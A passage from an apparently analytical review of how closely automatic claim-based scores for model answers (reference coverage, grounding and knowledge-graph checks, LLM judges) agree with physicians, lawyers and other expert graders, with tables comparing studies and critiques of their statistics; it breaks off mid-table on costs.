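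Unlike a physician's ordinary answer, these lists could include only claims that followed from the documents, so the physicians left out correct facts that the search hadn't found. The lists also have no must-have labels. In one published example, the question is which anticoagulant suits a woman with atrial fibrillation and reduced kidney function. The five reference claims favour apixaban, but one of them gives the reduced dose of another drug, rivaroxaban. An answer that recommended apixaban for the right reasons but never mentioned rivaroxaban would cover four of the five claims, or 0.80.

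GPT-5.5 does the matching, and the published score is F1, which combines coverage and precision. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 agreed with the physicians' majority on 92.5% of 200 claims (kappa 0.85). K-QA's matcher, GPT-4, agreed with a physician majority on 83.0% of statements, but it chose among three labels rather than GPT-5.5's two. A second matcher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with GPT-5.5 on 89.8% of 200 claims. The models' F1 scores were 0.7 to 1.1 points lower when Gemini did the matching.

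Physicians also ranked the outputs of eight models directly, and their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the ranking by F1. When a small entailment classifier replaced GPT-5.5 as the matcher, the correlation was 0.94. This agreement is strong, but with only eight models, a rough 95% confidence interval for 0.97 runs from about 0.8 to 0.99. The paper doesn't name the eight models. If they are the ones it lists when comparing GPT-5.5 with Gemini, their F1 scores range from 58.7 to 82.6, so several pairs were easy to tell apart.

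The reported correlations are slightly odd. If two rankings of eight models have no ties and differ only in the order of two neighbours, their correlation is 0.976, and the next possible value is 0.952. A value of 0.97 therefore implies that there was a tie or that the figure was truncated instead of rounded. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.98 between the F1 rankings from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but both rankings put the eight listed models in the same order, which would give 1.00. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion much, but checking the result would require the physicians' raw rankings.

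A bigger concern is that one group built the benchmark and trained the model that came first on it, with an F1 of 82.6 to GPT-4o's 79.2. The physicians who wrote the reference claims also rated the models' outputs later, though they didn't know which model had written which output. The scoring may also favour MedAgent-R1's format. Each reference claim contains one fact, but the method splits the models' outputs into sentences, which can contain several. MedAgent-R1's format encourages one cited fact per sentence, which makes a sentence more likely to be exactly equivalent to a reference claim. The physicians' ranking suggests that this effect was small. Still, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results need testing on other benchmarks.

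### Checking claims against documents and patient records

Agreement on context grounding doesn't validate coverage, but it does show how well a model can judge support in medical text.

Chen and colleagues had two physicians decide whether the cited sources supported 300 of the models' claims. The physicians agreed with each other slightly more (kappa 0.87) than with GPT-5.5 (kappa 0.82, with 91.3% of verdicts matching). They rejected 29.9% of the claims from a version of MedAgent-R1 trained only to give correct answers, and 5.2% of those from the full version. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected 31.8% and 4.7%. The closeness of these percentages is hard to interpret because the physicians' sample deliberately included extra claims that the automatic check had rejected, which should have pushed their percentages well above those for the whole benchmark.

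Ji and colleagues compared MedRAGChecker's grounding score with ratings of whole answers. They used 100 questions from four medical datasets, with answers from up to four language models. Two graduate students with training in biomedical or health sciences rated each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and completeness. The paper doesn't describe them as clinicians. The grounding score had a rank correlation of 0.47 with their correctness ratings.

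The raters often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.32 for correctness and 0.27 for completeness. Their correctness scores were at least two points apart in 34 cases, most often (18 cases) because they disagreed about whether an answer to only part of a question could count as correct. This disagreement limits how high the correlation could go. If 0.32 is a fair estimate of one rater's reliability, the average of two raters has a reliability of about 0.48, and the highest possible correlation is the square root of that, about 0.70. On that estimate, the observed correlation of 0.47 is about two-thirds of the maximum.

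Grounding also differs from correctness, so even a perfect grounding score might not reach that limit. Ji and colleagues don't report a correlation between grounding and completeness, the rating closest to reference coverage.

Some of the paper's other figures are hard to use. It lists positive correlations with correctness for the hallucination rate (0.23) and safety errors (0.36), although both should fall as correctness rises. It may be giving only the size of each correlation, without its sign. The paper also reports that adding a knowledge graph improved the verdicts. On 86 claims where this changed the verdict, the raters agreed with the new verdict 69.8% of the time and with the old one 63.4% of the time. But a rater's label can match at most one of two different verdicts, so these percentages can't both describe the same claims.

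Researchers have also tested metrics on summaries of hospital stays, which are much longer than answers to patients and draw on dozens of notes. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) had six clinicians check 29 summaries of HIV patients' hospital stays, all written by one model. The researchers highlighted each diagnosis, drug and action in the 245 sentences, and the clinicians marked each one as correct, incorrect, missing important details or absent from the patient's notes. The labels didn't cover problems that a summary left out entirely, because there was no text to highlight.

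General-purpose metrics partly agreed with the clinicians' labels because they gave high scores to text copied from the notes. Copying was a good sign of accuracy for that model, but it would be a poor one for current models, which rephrase more. Agreement was highest when the metrics scored one sentence at a time against a few relevant sentences from the notes. This supports checking small units of text, although most of these metrics did not split summaries into claims.

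Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, ran a much larger test using the records of 100 intensive-care patients and two summaries of each hospital stay, one by the patient's doctors and one by Llama 3.1 70B. They split the summaries into whole sentences and also into single claims, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's record. The labelling took 1,618 hours. Other physicians settled the 478 statements for which all three clinicians chose different labels.

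VeriFact, the automatic checker, searches the record for up to 50 relevant facts and has a language model choose one of the same three labels. On the model-written summaries, it matched the final human label for 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues compare the 92.7% with the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5%, and suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task.

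Comparing VeriFact's 92.7% with the clinicians' 88.5% is too generous to VeriFact, because the first figure is for sentences and the second is for claims. Clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences. On claims, VeriFact's 88.8% is almost the same as the clinicians' 88.5%. As in K-QA, the final label is also easier to match than one clinician's label. If nearly all disagreements were two against one, an average clinician would match the majority on about 94% of claims and 92% of sentences. VeriFact was therefore close to the clinicians' level but not clearly above it.

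Most statements in the model-written summaries had support, so the high percentages come mainly from easy cases. When at least one clinician marked a statement as not supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. This figure is low partly because the group excludes every statement that all three clinicians accepted. But a two-to-one split gives a pairwise agreement of 33%, so all three can seldom have agreed that a statement was unsupported, and no checker can reliably match them on these errors.

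Agreement between clinicians was lower on claims from the doctors' own summaries, at 73.3%. VeriFact matched the clinicians on 79.2% of these claims after Chung and colleagues merged "not supported" and "not addressed" into one label. VeriFact doesn't check for omissions, and the researchers didn't ask clinicians to rate whole summaries.

### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

FAITH, the method in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, measures factual precision without a reference answer. GPT-4o breaks an answer into claims that each link two medical concepts, such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis". FAITH then looks for the shortest path between the two concepts in a graph of 3.4 million concepts. A claim scores higher if the path is short and the relations along it resemble the one in the claim. The answer's score is the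 average over its claims, excluding any with a concept that isn't in the graph.

FAITH's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.696 with the ratings of 20 UK clinicians, each with at least five years of practice. The clinicians rated answers to 16 questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the official answer key. Each clinician rated five answers, and at least two clinicians rated each answer. Agreement between the clinicians had a kappa of 0.64.

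BLEU reached only 0.081 on the same answers. FAITH also did better than FActScore and MEDCON, which measures the overlap in medical concepts between an answer and a reference, but the paper gives their results only in a chart. The comparison with BLEU and MEDCON is hard to interpret because both need a reference answer, and the official answers were among those the clinicians rated.

The sample has at most 48 answers, three for each of 16 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.696 is about 0.51 to 0.82. The clinicians rated the official answers highest, GPT-4o's second and Llama 3.1's lowest. A metric could correlate well with their ratings on this sample by scoring the three sources in the same order, even if it couldn't distinguish good from bad answers by the same model.

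For each answer they didn't consider fully factual, the clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim. In 83.6% of these answers, that claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims. This would help a reviewer find errors, though five claims may be a large part of a short answer.

A second test used FactPICO, a set of 345 clinical trial summaries written by Alpaca, Llama 2 and GPT-4, which experts had already rated for factuality. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts' ratings and ranked the three models in the same order.

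### Comparing whole texts with doctors' answers

In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) used reference answers but did not test a claim-based score. MORQA contains medical questions in English and Chinese, many with photographs of wounds or skin problems. Doctors wrote several reference answers to most of the questions. For the English wound and skin questions, two practising doctors rated each model's answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 on overall quality and on criteria such as completeness. Yim and colleagues compared these ratings with older text metrics and with grades that language models gave to whole answers.

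MORQA averages three correlation statistics for each metric. The best metric on each of the three English datasets was a language model's grade, with an average between 0.40 and 0.43, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for ROUGE-L. Agreement on completeness was lower, at best 0.24 for skin questions and 0.31 for wounds. It may still be possible to measure completeness automatically, because the prompt for the main graders asked for one score that combined completeness with correctness. A coverage score measures completeness more directly and might do better, but MORQA doesn't test that.

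Reference answers improved agreement with the doctors in the study. On skin questions, GPT-4o's average correlation with the doctors was 0.18 without a reference answer and 0.42 with one. Adding more references didn't raise it further, but on wound questions the correlation rose steadily from 0.24 with none to 0.38 with three.

### The results side by side

The table groups the results by what each method compared the text with. Only the first three rows test matching against reference claims.

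| Test | Text compared with | Who judged | Sample | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFaith-Eval, matching | Physicians' claims | Physician majority | 200 claims | 92.5% agreement | Claim |
| MedFaith-Eval, ranking by F1 | Physicians' claims | Physicians | 8 models | Rank correlation 0.97 | Model |
| K-QA, matching | Physicians' claims | Majority of 3 physicians | 402 statements from 50 answers | 83.0% agreement | Claim |
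| MedFaith-Eval, citations | Cited documents | 2 physicians | 300 claims from 2 models | 91.3% agreement | Claim |
| MedRAGChecker | Retrieved documents | 2 graduate students | 100 questions, up to 4 models | Rank correlation 0.47 | Answer |
| VeriFact, model-written text | Patient's record | 3 clinicians per statement | Summaries for 100 patients | 88.8% (claims), 92.7% (sentences) | Claim or sentence |
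| FAITH, multiple-choice questions | Knowledge graph | 20 clinicians | 16 questions, 2 models and official answers | Pearson 0.696 | Answer |
| FAITH on FactPICO | Knowledge graph | Experts | 345 summaries, 3 models | Pearson 0.61; same order of models | Answer and model |
| MORQA, best metric | Doctors' answers, not split into claims | Mostly 2 doctors per dataset | 3 English datasets | Average correlation 0.40 to 0.43 | Answer |

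### Are rankings more reliable than scores for single answers?

The studies differ in too many ways to confirm the apparent pattern in the table, that automatic scores rank models very well but are only moderately good at judging single answers. The 0.97 measures agreement between overlap with physicians' claims and the physicians' own ranking of models, while the 0.47 measures agreement between grounding in documents and students' ratings of correctness. If Ji and colleagues had measured reference coverage and asked physicians about completeness, their correlation for single answers might have been much higher.

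A fair test would use the same metric and the same answers to measure agreement on single answers and on model rankings. FAITH's test on FactPICO does so, with a correlation of 0.61 for single summaries and a perfect ranking of the three models. But a random ranking of three models would be right one time in six. Ji and colleagues report that "model rankings remained stable", with a correlation of 0.94, but don't explain what they compared. They can't have simply compared two rankings of their four models, because without ties the two highest possible correlations are 1.0 and 0.8.

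Chen and colleagues come close to a fair test for claims that physicians wrote. Physicians rated outputs for 200 questions on accuracy, use of evidence and safety. Their ratings for use of evidence had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-5.5's overall grade for factual support. The result suggests agreement on single answers doesn't have to be low, although that grade isn't a claim-based score. The paper doesn't compare the physicians' ratings with F1, and the physicians didn't rate completeness.

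There is still good statistical reason to expect the pattern, because random errors on single answers largely cancel out when scores are averaged. If a matcher judges 92.5% of reference claims correctly and its errors are independent, it will get all five verdicts right for only 68% of answers with five reference claims.

An invented example shows how much the correlation itself can change. Suppose that the standard deviation of true average coverage across models is 5 percentage points, and that of each model's answers around its average is 15 points. The metric adds a random error to each answer's score, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

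| What the correlation compares | Correlation with true coverage |
|---|---|
| Single answers | 0.53 |
| Models' averages over 100 questions | 0.90 |
| Models' averages over 800 questions | 0.98 |

The metric is equally inaccurate in all three rows, so the same metric can have a correlation of about 0.5 for single answers and above 0.9 for models.

Ji and colleagues' data show a similar pattern when two matchers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, label the same claims against the same evidence. The two models agreed on 96.2% of labels for questions about medical research, but on only 32.1% for patients' questions from Reddit (kappa 0.13). On the Reddit questions, GPT-4.1 judged that 48.0% of one answering model's claims contradicted the evidence, while GPT-4o judged that 4.5% did. Yet both matchers ranked the four answering models in the same order by share of supported claims on all four datasets. The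 order was fairly easy to get right because one of the models was much worse than the others. These results also measure agreement between two matchers, not with clinicians, and two matchers can make the same mistake.

The pattern is therefore probably real for random errors, but these studies don't show how large it is for reference coverage. Hospitals have some evidence for using coverage to choose between models, but almost none for using it to decide which single answers are safe to send to patients.

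### When metrics and clinicians rank differently

Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same kind of writer. MORQA has the clearest example. Yim and colleagues took wound questions that three doctors had answered, scored each doctor's answer against the other two, and scored GPT-4o's answers against all three. The table gives the English results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Score | Doctors' answers | GPT-4o's answers |
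|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 |
| BERTScore | 0.663 | 0.664 |
| GPT-4o's grade | 0.552 | 0.615 |
| Experts' judgement | 0.975 | 0.863 |

All four automatic scores were higher for GPT-4o's answers than for the doctors', but the experts rated the doctors' answers higher. On the Chinese version, the gap between the experts' ratings was wider (0.975 for the doctors and 0.661 for GPT-4o), while GPT-4o gave its own answers 0.783 and the doctors' 0.660.

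The comparison isn't quite even. GPT-4o's answers had three references to match and the doctors' had two, an advantage that might explain the small differences in BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore on the English questions. GPT-4o also graded its own answers. The experts' figure for the doctors is the share of colleagues' answers the experts found acceptable, while the figure for GPT-4o comes from the ratings of models' answers.

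The scores given to the doctors' own answers are more informative. Doctors accepted 97.5% of each other's answers, but GPT-4o gave the same answers an average of only 0.552 out of 1 when it compared them with colleagues' answers. At least some of the lost points were probably due to the doctors choosing different things to mention. Good answers could get low coverage scores for the same reason. If one doctor recommends a dressing and another recommends an urgent check for infection, neither answer covers the other's claims, even if both are reasonable. A model that imitates the usual content of reference answers could then outscore a doctor.

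Checking against records can give a model a higher score than doctors for a reason unrelated to quality. In Chung and colleagues' study, the patients' doctors had spoken to them and read notes from other parts of the hospital, which the research dataset lacks. Their summaries therefore contained many true statements that the record in the dataset couldn't support. Llama was given only that record, so more of its statements had support. The clinicians who labelled the statements also had to judge them by the record, so their labels showed the same difference. Even a checker that matched every label would therefore have scored the model's summaries higher, although nobody had asked the clinicians which summaries were better.

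## Agreement with graders in law, finance, science and business

Outside medicine, few available tests compare claim-based scores with the judgement of practising specialists. Two studies below used expert graders, one in law and the other in climate documents, but both tested methods that check an answer against source documents. The tests that measured how many reference claims an answer covered used general annotators. In those tests, the scores agreed well with the annotators on which systems are best, but less well on single answers.

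### RAGChecker's 280 pairs of answers

Ru and colleagues built eight systems by combining two search methods with four language models that were current in early 2024. For each of the 28 possible pairs of systems, they took one question from each of ten domains, including finance, science, technology and biomedicine, which gave 280 pairs of answers.

Two annotators compared each pair of answers on correctness, completeness and overall quality, choosing one of five options from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". The researchers converted these choices to numbers from −2 to 2 and correlated them with the difference between the two answers' metric scores. Comparing answers to the same question avoids the problem of question difficulty in Brabant's telecom study.

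The table gives Pearson's correlation first and Spearman's second.

| Score | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker | 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.61 |
| RAGAS answer similarity | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.48 / 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.43 / 0.43 |
| RAGAS faithfulness | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| One annotator with the other | 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.69 |

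The paper labels the RAGChecker scores only as the "same metric as human". This presumably means precision for correctness, recall (reference coverage) for completeness and F1 for overall quality.

RAGChecker did best in every column except the Spearman correlation for completeness, where RAGAS answer similarity had 0.61 and RAGChecker had 0.58. That difference is too small to mean much with 280 pairs. RAGAS answer similarity doesn't use claims. It measures how close the embeddings of the whole answer and the whole reference answer are. RAGAS faithfulness, which measures how well the context supports the answer, had almost no relation to what the annotators preferred.

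With 280 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for RAGChecker's overall correlation of 0.62 is about 0.54 to 0.69. Ru and colleagues treat the correlation of 0.70 between annotators as the upper limit for a metric. By Cumlin's formula, though, a perfect metric could have a correlation of √0.70 ≈ 0.84 with a single annotator, so RAGChecker had more room to improve than the table suggests.

RAGChecker's annotators were seven in-house staff and three graduate students, and the paper doesn't mention expertise in any of the ten domains. Next to each answer, they saw a critique that GPT-4 had written after comparing the answer with the reference, and they were instructed to consult it. The critique could help a non-specialist judge a biomedical answer, but the judgement would then depend partly on how well the answer matched the reference, which RAGChecker also measures.

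The "finance" and "science" labels don't imply professional work either. One finance question is whether it is safer to send a credit card number through a web form or by email. In six domains, including these two, GPT-4 wrote the reference answers by expanding short human ones. The correlation of 0.62 is good evidence of agreement with careful general readers, but it doesn't show whether a banker or a chemist would agree.

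### Lawyers grading answers about contracts

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) used legal experts in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*. The researchers work at Robin AI, which sells legal AI, and at Amazon Web Services. They first asked four lawyers how they review an answer. The lawyers said they check it piece by piece against the contract, then look for omissions.

LeMAJ imitates this process. A language model reads the contract, splits the answer into "legal data points" and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then lists important points that the answer omitted and labels them missing. The scores are:

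- correctness = correct points ÷ (correct + incorrect points)
- precision = correct points ÷ (correct + irrelevant points)
- recall = correct points ÷ (correct + missing points)
- relevance = F1 of precision and recall

In the paper's example, a user asks about a contract's payment terms. The answer makes two correct points and one irrelevant one, and it omits the supplier's right to suspend services if the customer pays late. Precision and recall are both 2 ÷ 3, so relevance is 0.67.

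This recall looks like reference coverage, but it uses no expert-written list of points to cover. The model has to identify what is missing, which LLM judges did badly in Fox and colleagues' study of medical notes.

A legal expert scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and for relevance. The table shows the Pearson correlations with those scores on the researchers' own contract questions and on 170 answers about contracts from LegalBench, a public benchmark.

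| | Own contracts | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, LeMAJ | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Relevance, best other metric | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Correctness, LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Correctness, best other metric | 0.16 | 0.20 |

LeMAJ beat every other method tested, even BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, which use reference answers. But none of those methods splits a reference answer into claims, so the comparison doesn't show whether LeMAJ is better than reference coverage.

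Much of the 0.70 correlation for correctness probably depends on whether LeMAJ detected 20 wrong or partly wrong answers that the researchers added by hand, because the models made so few errors on LegalBench. Errors were rare in the company's own data too, where human reviewers marked only 24 of 2,144 points as incorrect, and the correlation there was 0.26. The judge was also a newer version of the model that had written the answers (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the test doesn't rule out a bias toward answers from its own model family.

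Two legal experts graded the same 150 LegalBench answers, first on the five-point scale and then by labelling data points that LeMAJ had split from each answer. Their agreement on correctness rose from 77% to 88%, but their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 53% to 54%. Splitting the answers did little to help them agree on what an answer should have included. A reference answer would settle this before grading starts, although it might record only one lawyer's opinion.

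Enguehard and colleagues also traced 212 of LeMAJ's labelling errors. The most common cause was leniency about missing detail, which led to 90 errors. Only 34 arose because LeMAJ had divided the text differently from the human reviewers. A smaller model, Claude Haiku, did much worse as the judge. Without extra training, it never labelled any point as incorrect.

The researchers suggest letting answers with high scores skip a lawyer's detailed review, and estimate that this would save up to 50% of reviewing time on their own data and up to 30% on LegalBench. The answers that passed had high human scores on average, but a random selection would have too, because most answers were correct. The share of bad answers that pass matters more for this purpose than the average score.

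### Expert checklists in nine fields

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) covers more professional work than any other study here. It has 1,050 examples of 11 tasks, such as summarising a lawsuit, describing a protein and reporting on a company's environmental and social record. Experts designed or validated a checklist for each task. The lawsuit checklist has 26 items, including the remedy the plaintiff wants.

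Scoring takes three steps:

1. A language model finds the content for each checklist item in the human reference.
2. Another model does the same for the output under test.
3. GPT-4o compares the two versions of each item.

Recall is the share of checklist items for which the output contains everything in the reference. It is reference coverage counted by item instead of by claim, and one item can hold many facts. In an example from the grading prompt, a model that lists 15 of the 17 dates on which a court issued decrees should be marked as failing the item.

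This strictness helps explain the low scores. The best of 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average F1 of 26.8%, although the models' outputs addressed more than 67% of the checklist items. On the finance task, models that addressed more items tended to score lower. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't identify which facts in the long company documents mattered most to investors and other stakeholders.

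Human reviewers found that GPT-4o faithfully extracted the content of legal summaries and clinical notes in at least 95% of cases. GPT-4o's and Gemini's judgements of whether items matched also agreed closely on four tasks, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.89. Neither of these checks on the scoring method involved comparing final scores with experts' grades of the outputs, so it remains unknown whether the experts who decided what the benchmark should measure would rank the models in the same order as the scores.

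There is little evidence for finance, because neither this benchmark nor RAGChecker gives a separate figure for agreement with specialists. The evidence for business comes from Brabant's telecom study, whose raters specialised in language models. Science has slightly more evidence, because the annotators in *StatefulDiscovery* had PhD-level training, but the scores that study tested did not measure coverage of a reference answer.

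### TREC's assessors and their lists of claims

*The Great Nugget Recall* uses the same metric and the same answers to rank both systems and single answers, which the medical studies mostly did not do. It covers 45 sets of answers from systems entered in the TREC 2024 competition, on 56 questions from Bing search logs.

Assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prepared the list of claims for each question. For 36 questions they edited a draft by GPT-4o, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20 they wrote the list themselves from relevant documents, which took about two and a half hours per question. The assessor who prepared each list then decided which of its claims each answer supported.

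The researchers compared the resulting scores with those from a fully automatic version, in which GPT-4o wrote the list and did the matching. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which the table also shows as the share of pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order, ignoring ties.

| What GPT-4o did | What the researchers ranked | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
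| Wrote the list and matched | Systems, by average score | 0.89 | 94% |
| Wrote the list and matched | Answers to one question, averaged over questions | 0.49 | 75% |
| Matched only, using the edited list | Answers to one question, averaged over questions | 0.66 | 83% |

All three rows use the 36 questions with edited lists and the strict score for vital claims. The gap between the first two rows confirms what the medical studies could only suggest, that the automatic score is reliable for ranking systems and much less so for ranking the answers to one question. An earlier analysis of 21 questions by Pradeep and colleagues found nearly the same gap, with a tau of 0.78 for systems and 0.52 within questions.

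The tau for systems was lower, at 0.73, for the 20 questions with handwritten lists. The smaller number of questions explains some of this, because a subset of 20 questions with edited lists gave 0.83. The rest may be because an assessor who edits GPT-4o's draft produces a list closer to GPT-4o's own than one who writes from scratch.

GPT-4o was also stricter than the assessors. With the edited lists, its strict scores were lower because it judged that answers fully supported 27% of the claims, compared with the assessors' 36%, and chose "partial support" nearly three times as often as they did.

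The human scores were also counts of supported claims, so the study shows how well GPT-4o can replace a person who counts claims, but not whether the count matches a reader's opinion of the answer. The paper also doesn't describe the assessors as specialists in the topics.

The 2025 competitions still combined human and automatic work. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes one in which people prepared the claims for every topic. Human assessors did most of the matching for short reports, and a Llama 3 model did it for long ones. The main competition moved to harder questions. It used 105 requests of several sentences each, which GPT-4.1 helped divide into smaller topics before people reviewed them (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, 2026).

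### The manual check in the LiveRAG Challenge

In LiveRAG, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first scored all the entries. Carmel and colleagues then had more than a dozen annotators check the 13 leading teams' answers to 105 questions. The annotators rated coverage, relatedness and quality from 0 to 2 instead of counting claims, and the organisers combined the three ratings into one score per team.

The automatic correctness score, which combines coverage and relatedness, had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the combined human score. Its correlation was 0.85 with quality, 0.82 with coverage and 0.60 with relatedness, on which most teams did very well. With 13 teams, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.88 correlation is about 0.65 to 0.96.

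The same four teams came top by both methods, well ahead of the others on the automatic score. Much of the correlation comes from that gap. Among the other nine teams, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.47. The two methods also ordered the top four differently, and the team that people ranked first came third on the automatic score. The check left out the weaker half of the field, though, and including it would probably have raised the correlation. The automatic score was good enough for choosing finalists, which is how the organisers used it, but not for awarding the prizes.

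The organisers call the annotators "qualified" but don't say in what field. Specialist knowledge might even have lowered agreement, because software generated the questions and reference answers from random web pages. One reference answer includes the claim that walking barefoot outdoors reduces signs of inflammation "in minutes". A physician would probably object to an answer that repeated this claim, but an annotator who rates coverage should give it full marks.

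### A climate metric that missed most unfaithful answers

Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025), in *Listen to the Context*, tested a version of RAGAS faithfulness on questions about climate policy. The metric doesn't measure coverage, but the test shows how a high agreement figure can mislead. GPT-4o checked each answer's claims against the retrieved passages, and an answer counted as faithful if the passages supported more than half of its claims. They compared these verdicts with experts' labels for 1,367 answers, which another team had collected.

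The metric agreed with the experts on 86.7% of the answers. It agreed with them on 93.7% of the answers they considered faithful, but only 29.5% of those they considered unfaithful. These percentages imply that the experts considered about 89% of the answers faithful, so a program that called every answer faithful would have agreed with them more often than the metric did.

The experts considered about 149 answers unfaithful, and the metric flagged about 44 of them. It also flagged about 77 answers that the experts had accepted, nearly two-thirds of all it flagged. Cohen's kappa is only about 0.25.

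The metric may not be the only reason for its disagreement with the experts. The team that collected the expert labels called them "too noisy" on faithfulness, and when Thulke and colleagues looked at some of the disagreements, they sided with the metric more often than with the experts. The threshold probably lowered agreement too. An answer with ten claims passes even if the passages support only six, but an expert might reject it for a single invented figure.

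A second test gave almost the opposite result. On 3,348 pairs of a climate claim and a piece of evidence, the same checker correctly classified 99.7% of the unsupported claims but only 20.6% of the supported ones. One claim was that global warming is driving polar bears toward extinction. The evidence mentioned the extinction or relocation of many species, including in the Arctic, but didn't name polar bears. Annotators had labelled the claim as supported and the checker rejected it, but the rejection seems defensible. A method that accepts too many claims on one dataset can therefore reject too many on another, so an agreement figure from one field is a poor guide to agreement in other fields.

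### Does agreement fall as the subject gets harder?

The table shows who the graders were in each study.

| Study | Graders | Scores checked against | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues | In-house staff and graduate students | Reference answers | 0.62 on pairs of answers |
| Enguehard and colleagues | Legal experts | Contracts | 0.35 to 0.37 on relevance, single answers |
| Ruan and colleagues | None for the final scores | Human references, by checklist | Not measured |
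| *The Great Nugget Recall* | NIST assessors | Lists of claims | Tau of 0.89 for systems, 0.49 within a question |
| Carmel and colleagues | Annotators of unstated background | Software-generated reference answers | 0.88 across 13 teams |
| Thulke and colleagues | Experts | Retrieved passages | 86.7% of answers |

Agreement looks lower for lawyers than for general annotators, but the studies differed in method as well as subject. Ru and colleagues used a reference to compare pairs of answers, while Enguehard and colleagues scored single answers without one. Nearly half of the legal answers were also fully relevant, which left less variation for a metric to detect.

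Comparisons within a single study are more useful. Ruan and colleagues tested whether cheaper models could replace GPT-4o as the judge, and found the lowest agreement on the two legal tasks, which were among the hardest for the tested models. They suggest that complex tasks are harder to grade reliably. But the study measured agreement between language models, and on one of the legal tasks every tested model had an F1 below 8%, so there was little variation in the scores to correlate.

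The grader's expertise and the difficulty of the subject can also have opposite effects on agreement. In Narayanan's study of news summaries, an LLM judge agreed far more with experts than with crowdworkers. Replacing general annotators with specialists might therefore raise agreement in one field and lower it in another.

A proper test would have specialists and general annotators grade the same answers in several fields, using one metric throughout. It would also need more data than Ru and colleagues' 28 pairs per domain, which give a correlation of 0.62 a confidence interval of about 0.32 to 0.81. A study would need about 760 pairs in each field to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a correlation of 0.60 in one field and 0.50 in another.

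In the TREC study, agreement within a question rose from 0.49 to 0.66 when people prepared the claims and GPT-4o only did the matching. The two legal experts agreed least about what an answer should include. Both results suggest that an organisation with a limited budget for specialists should first pay them to decide what belongs in the reference answer.

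## Is claim-by-claim scoring better than grading the whole answer?

Instead of splitting an expert's answer into claims, an evaluator can have a language model compare it with the answer being graded and give one overall grade, or check the answer being graded against a rubric that experts wrote for the question. Both methods can account for things a claim count ignores, such as how urgently a patient needs care. Very few studies have tested these methods and claim scoring on the same answers, so it is hard to tell whether they agree better with experts than claim scoring does.

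### How the two alternatives work

For whole-answer grading, the evaluator gives a judge model the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and a scale. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of patients' conversations with physicians, uses a three-point scale with GPT-4o as the judge:

- 1 if the explanation and next steps match the physician's, the physician's safety warnings are present, the urgency is the same and nothing is factually wrong;
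- 0.5 if the answer has exactly one fault from a short list, such as a missing warning or too much reassurance;
- 0 if the answer contains an error that could harm the patient, is dangerously calm or sends the patient to emergency care without good reason.

A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. An answer gains points for desirable behaviour and loses them for undesirable behaviour. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. The criteria cover medical content, communication, safety and whether the advice suits the patient's circumstances.

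A list of reference claims is in effect a simple rubric in which each criterion is whether the answer makes a particular claim. A fuller rubric can also include criteria such as whether the answer tells the patient to go to hospital today or avoids recommending a certain drug.

The three answers about ibuprofen and warfarin show how much the scoring method matters. Answer A covers three of the physician's five claims but says that food removes the bleeding risk. Answer B covers two claims and adds nothing else. Answer C covers all five but also recommends a potentially fatal dose of paracetamol. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points each for the bleeding risk and the advice to avoid ibuprofen, 4 for the warning signs, and 3 each for the alternative painkiller and the clotting tests. It deducts 8 points for advice that could cause serious harm, then divides the total by 20 to get the score.

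| Method | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference coverage | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Rubric with a penalty | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| *ThReadMed-QA* scale | 0 | 0.5 at most | 0 |

The rubric still puts C first, because the points for good advice outweigh the penalty. The penalty would have to exceed 10 points to put C below B. On the three-point scale, one dangerous error is enough for a zero. These scores assume a perfect grader, though, and a real judge may miss the dangerous dose.

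### What each method costs

The table combines K-QA's costs for reference answers with ClinConsensus's for rubrics.

| Method | Expert time per question | Model calls per answer |
|---|---|---|
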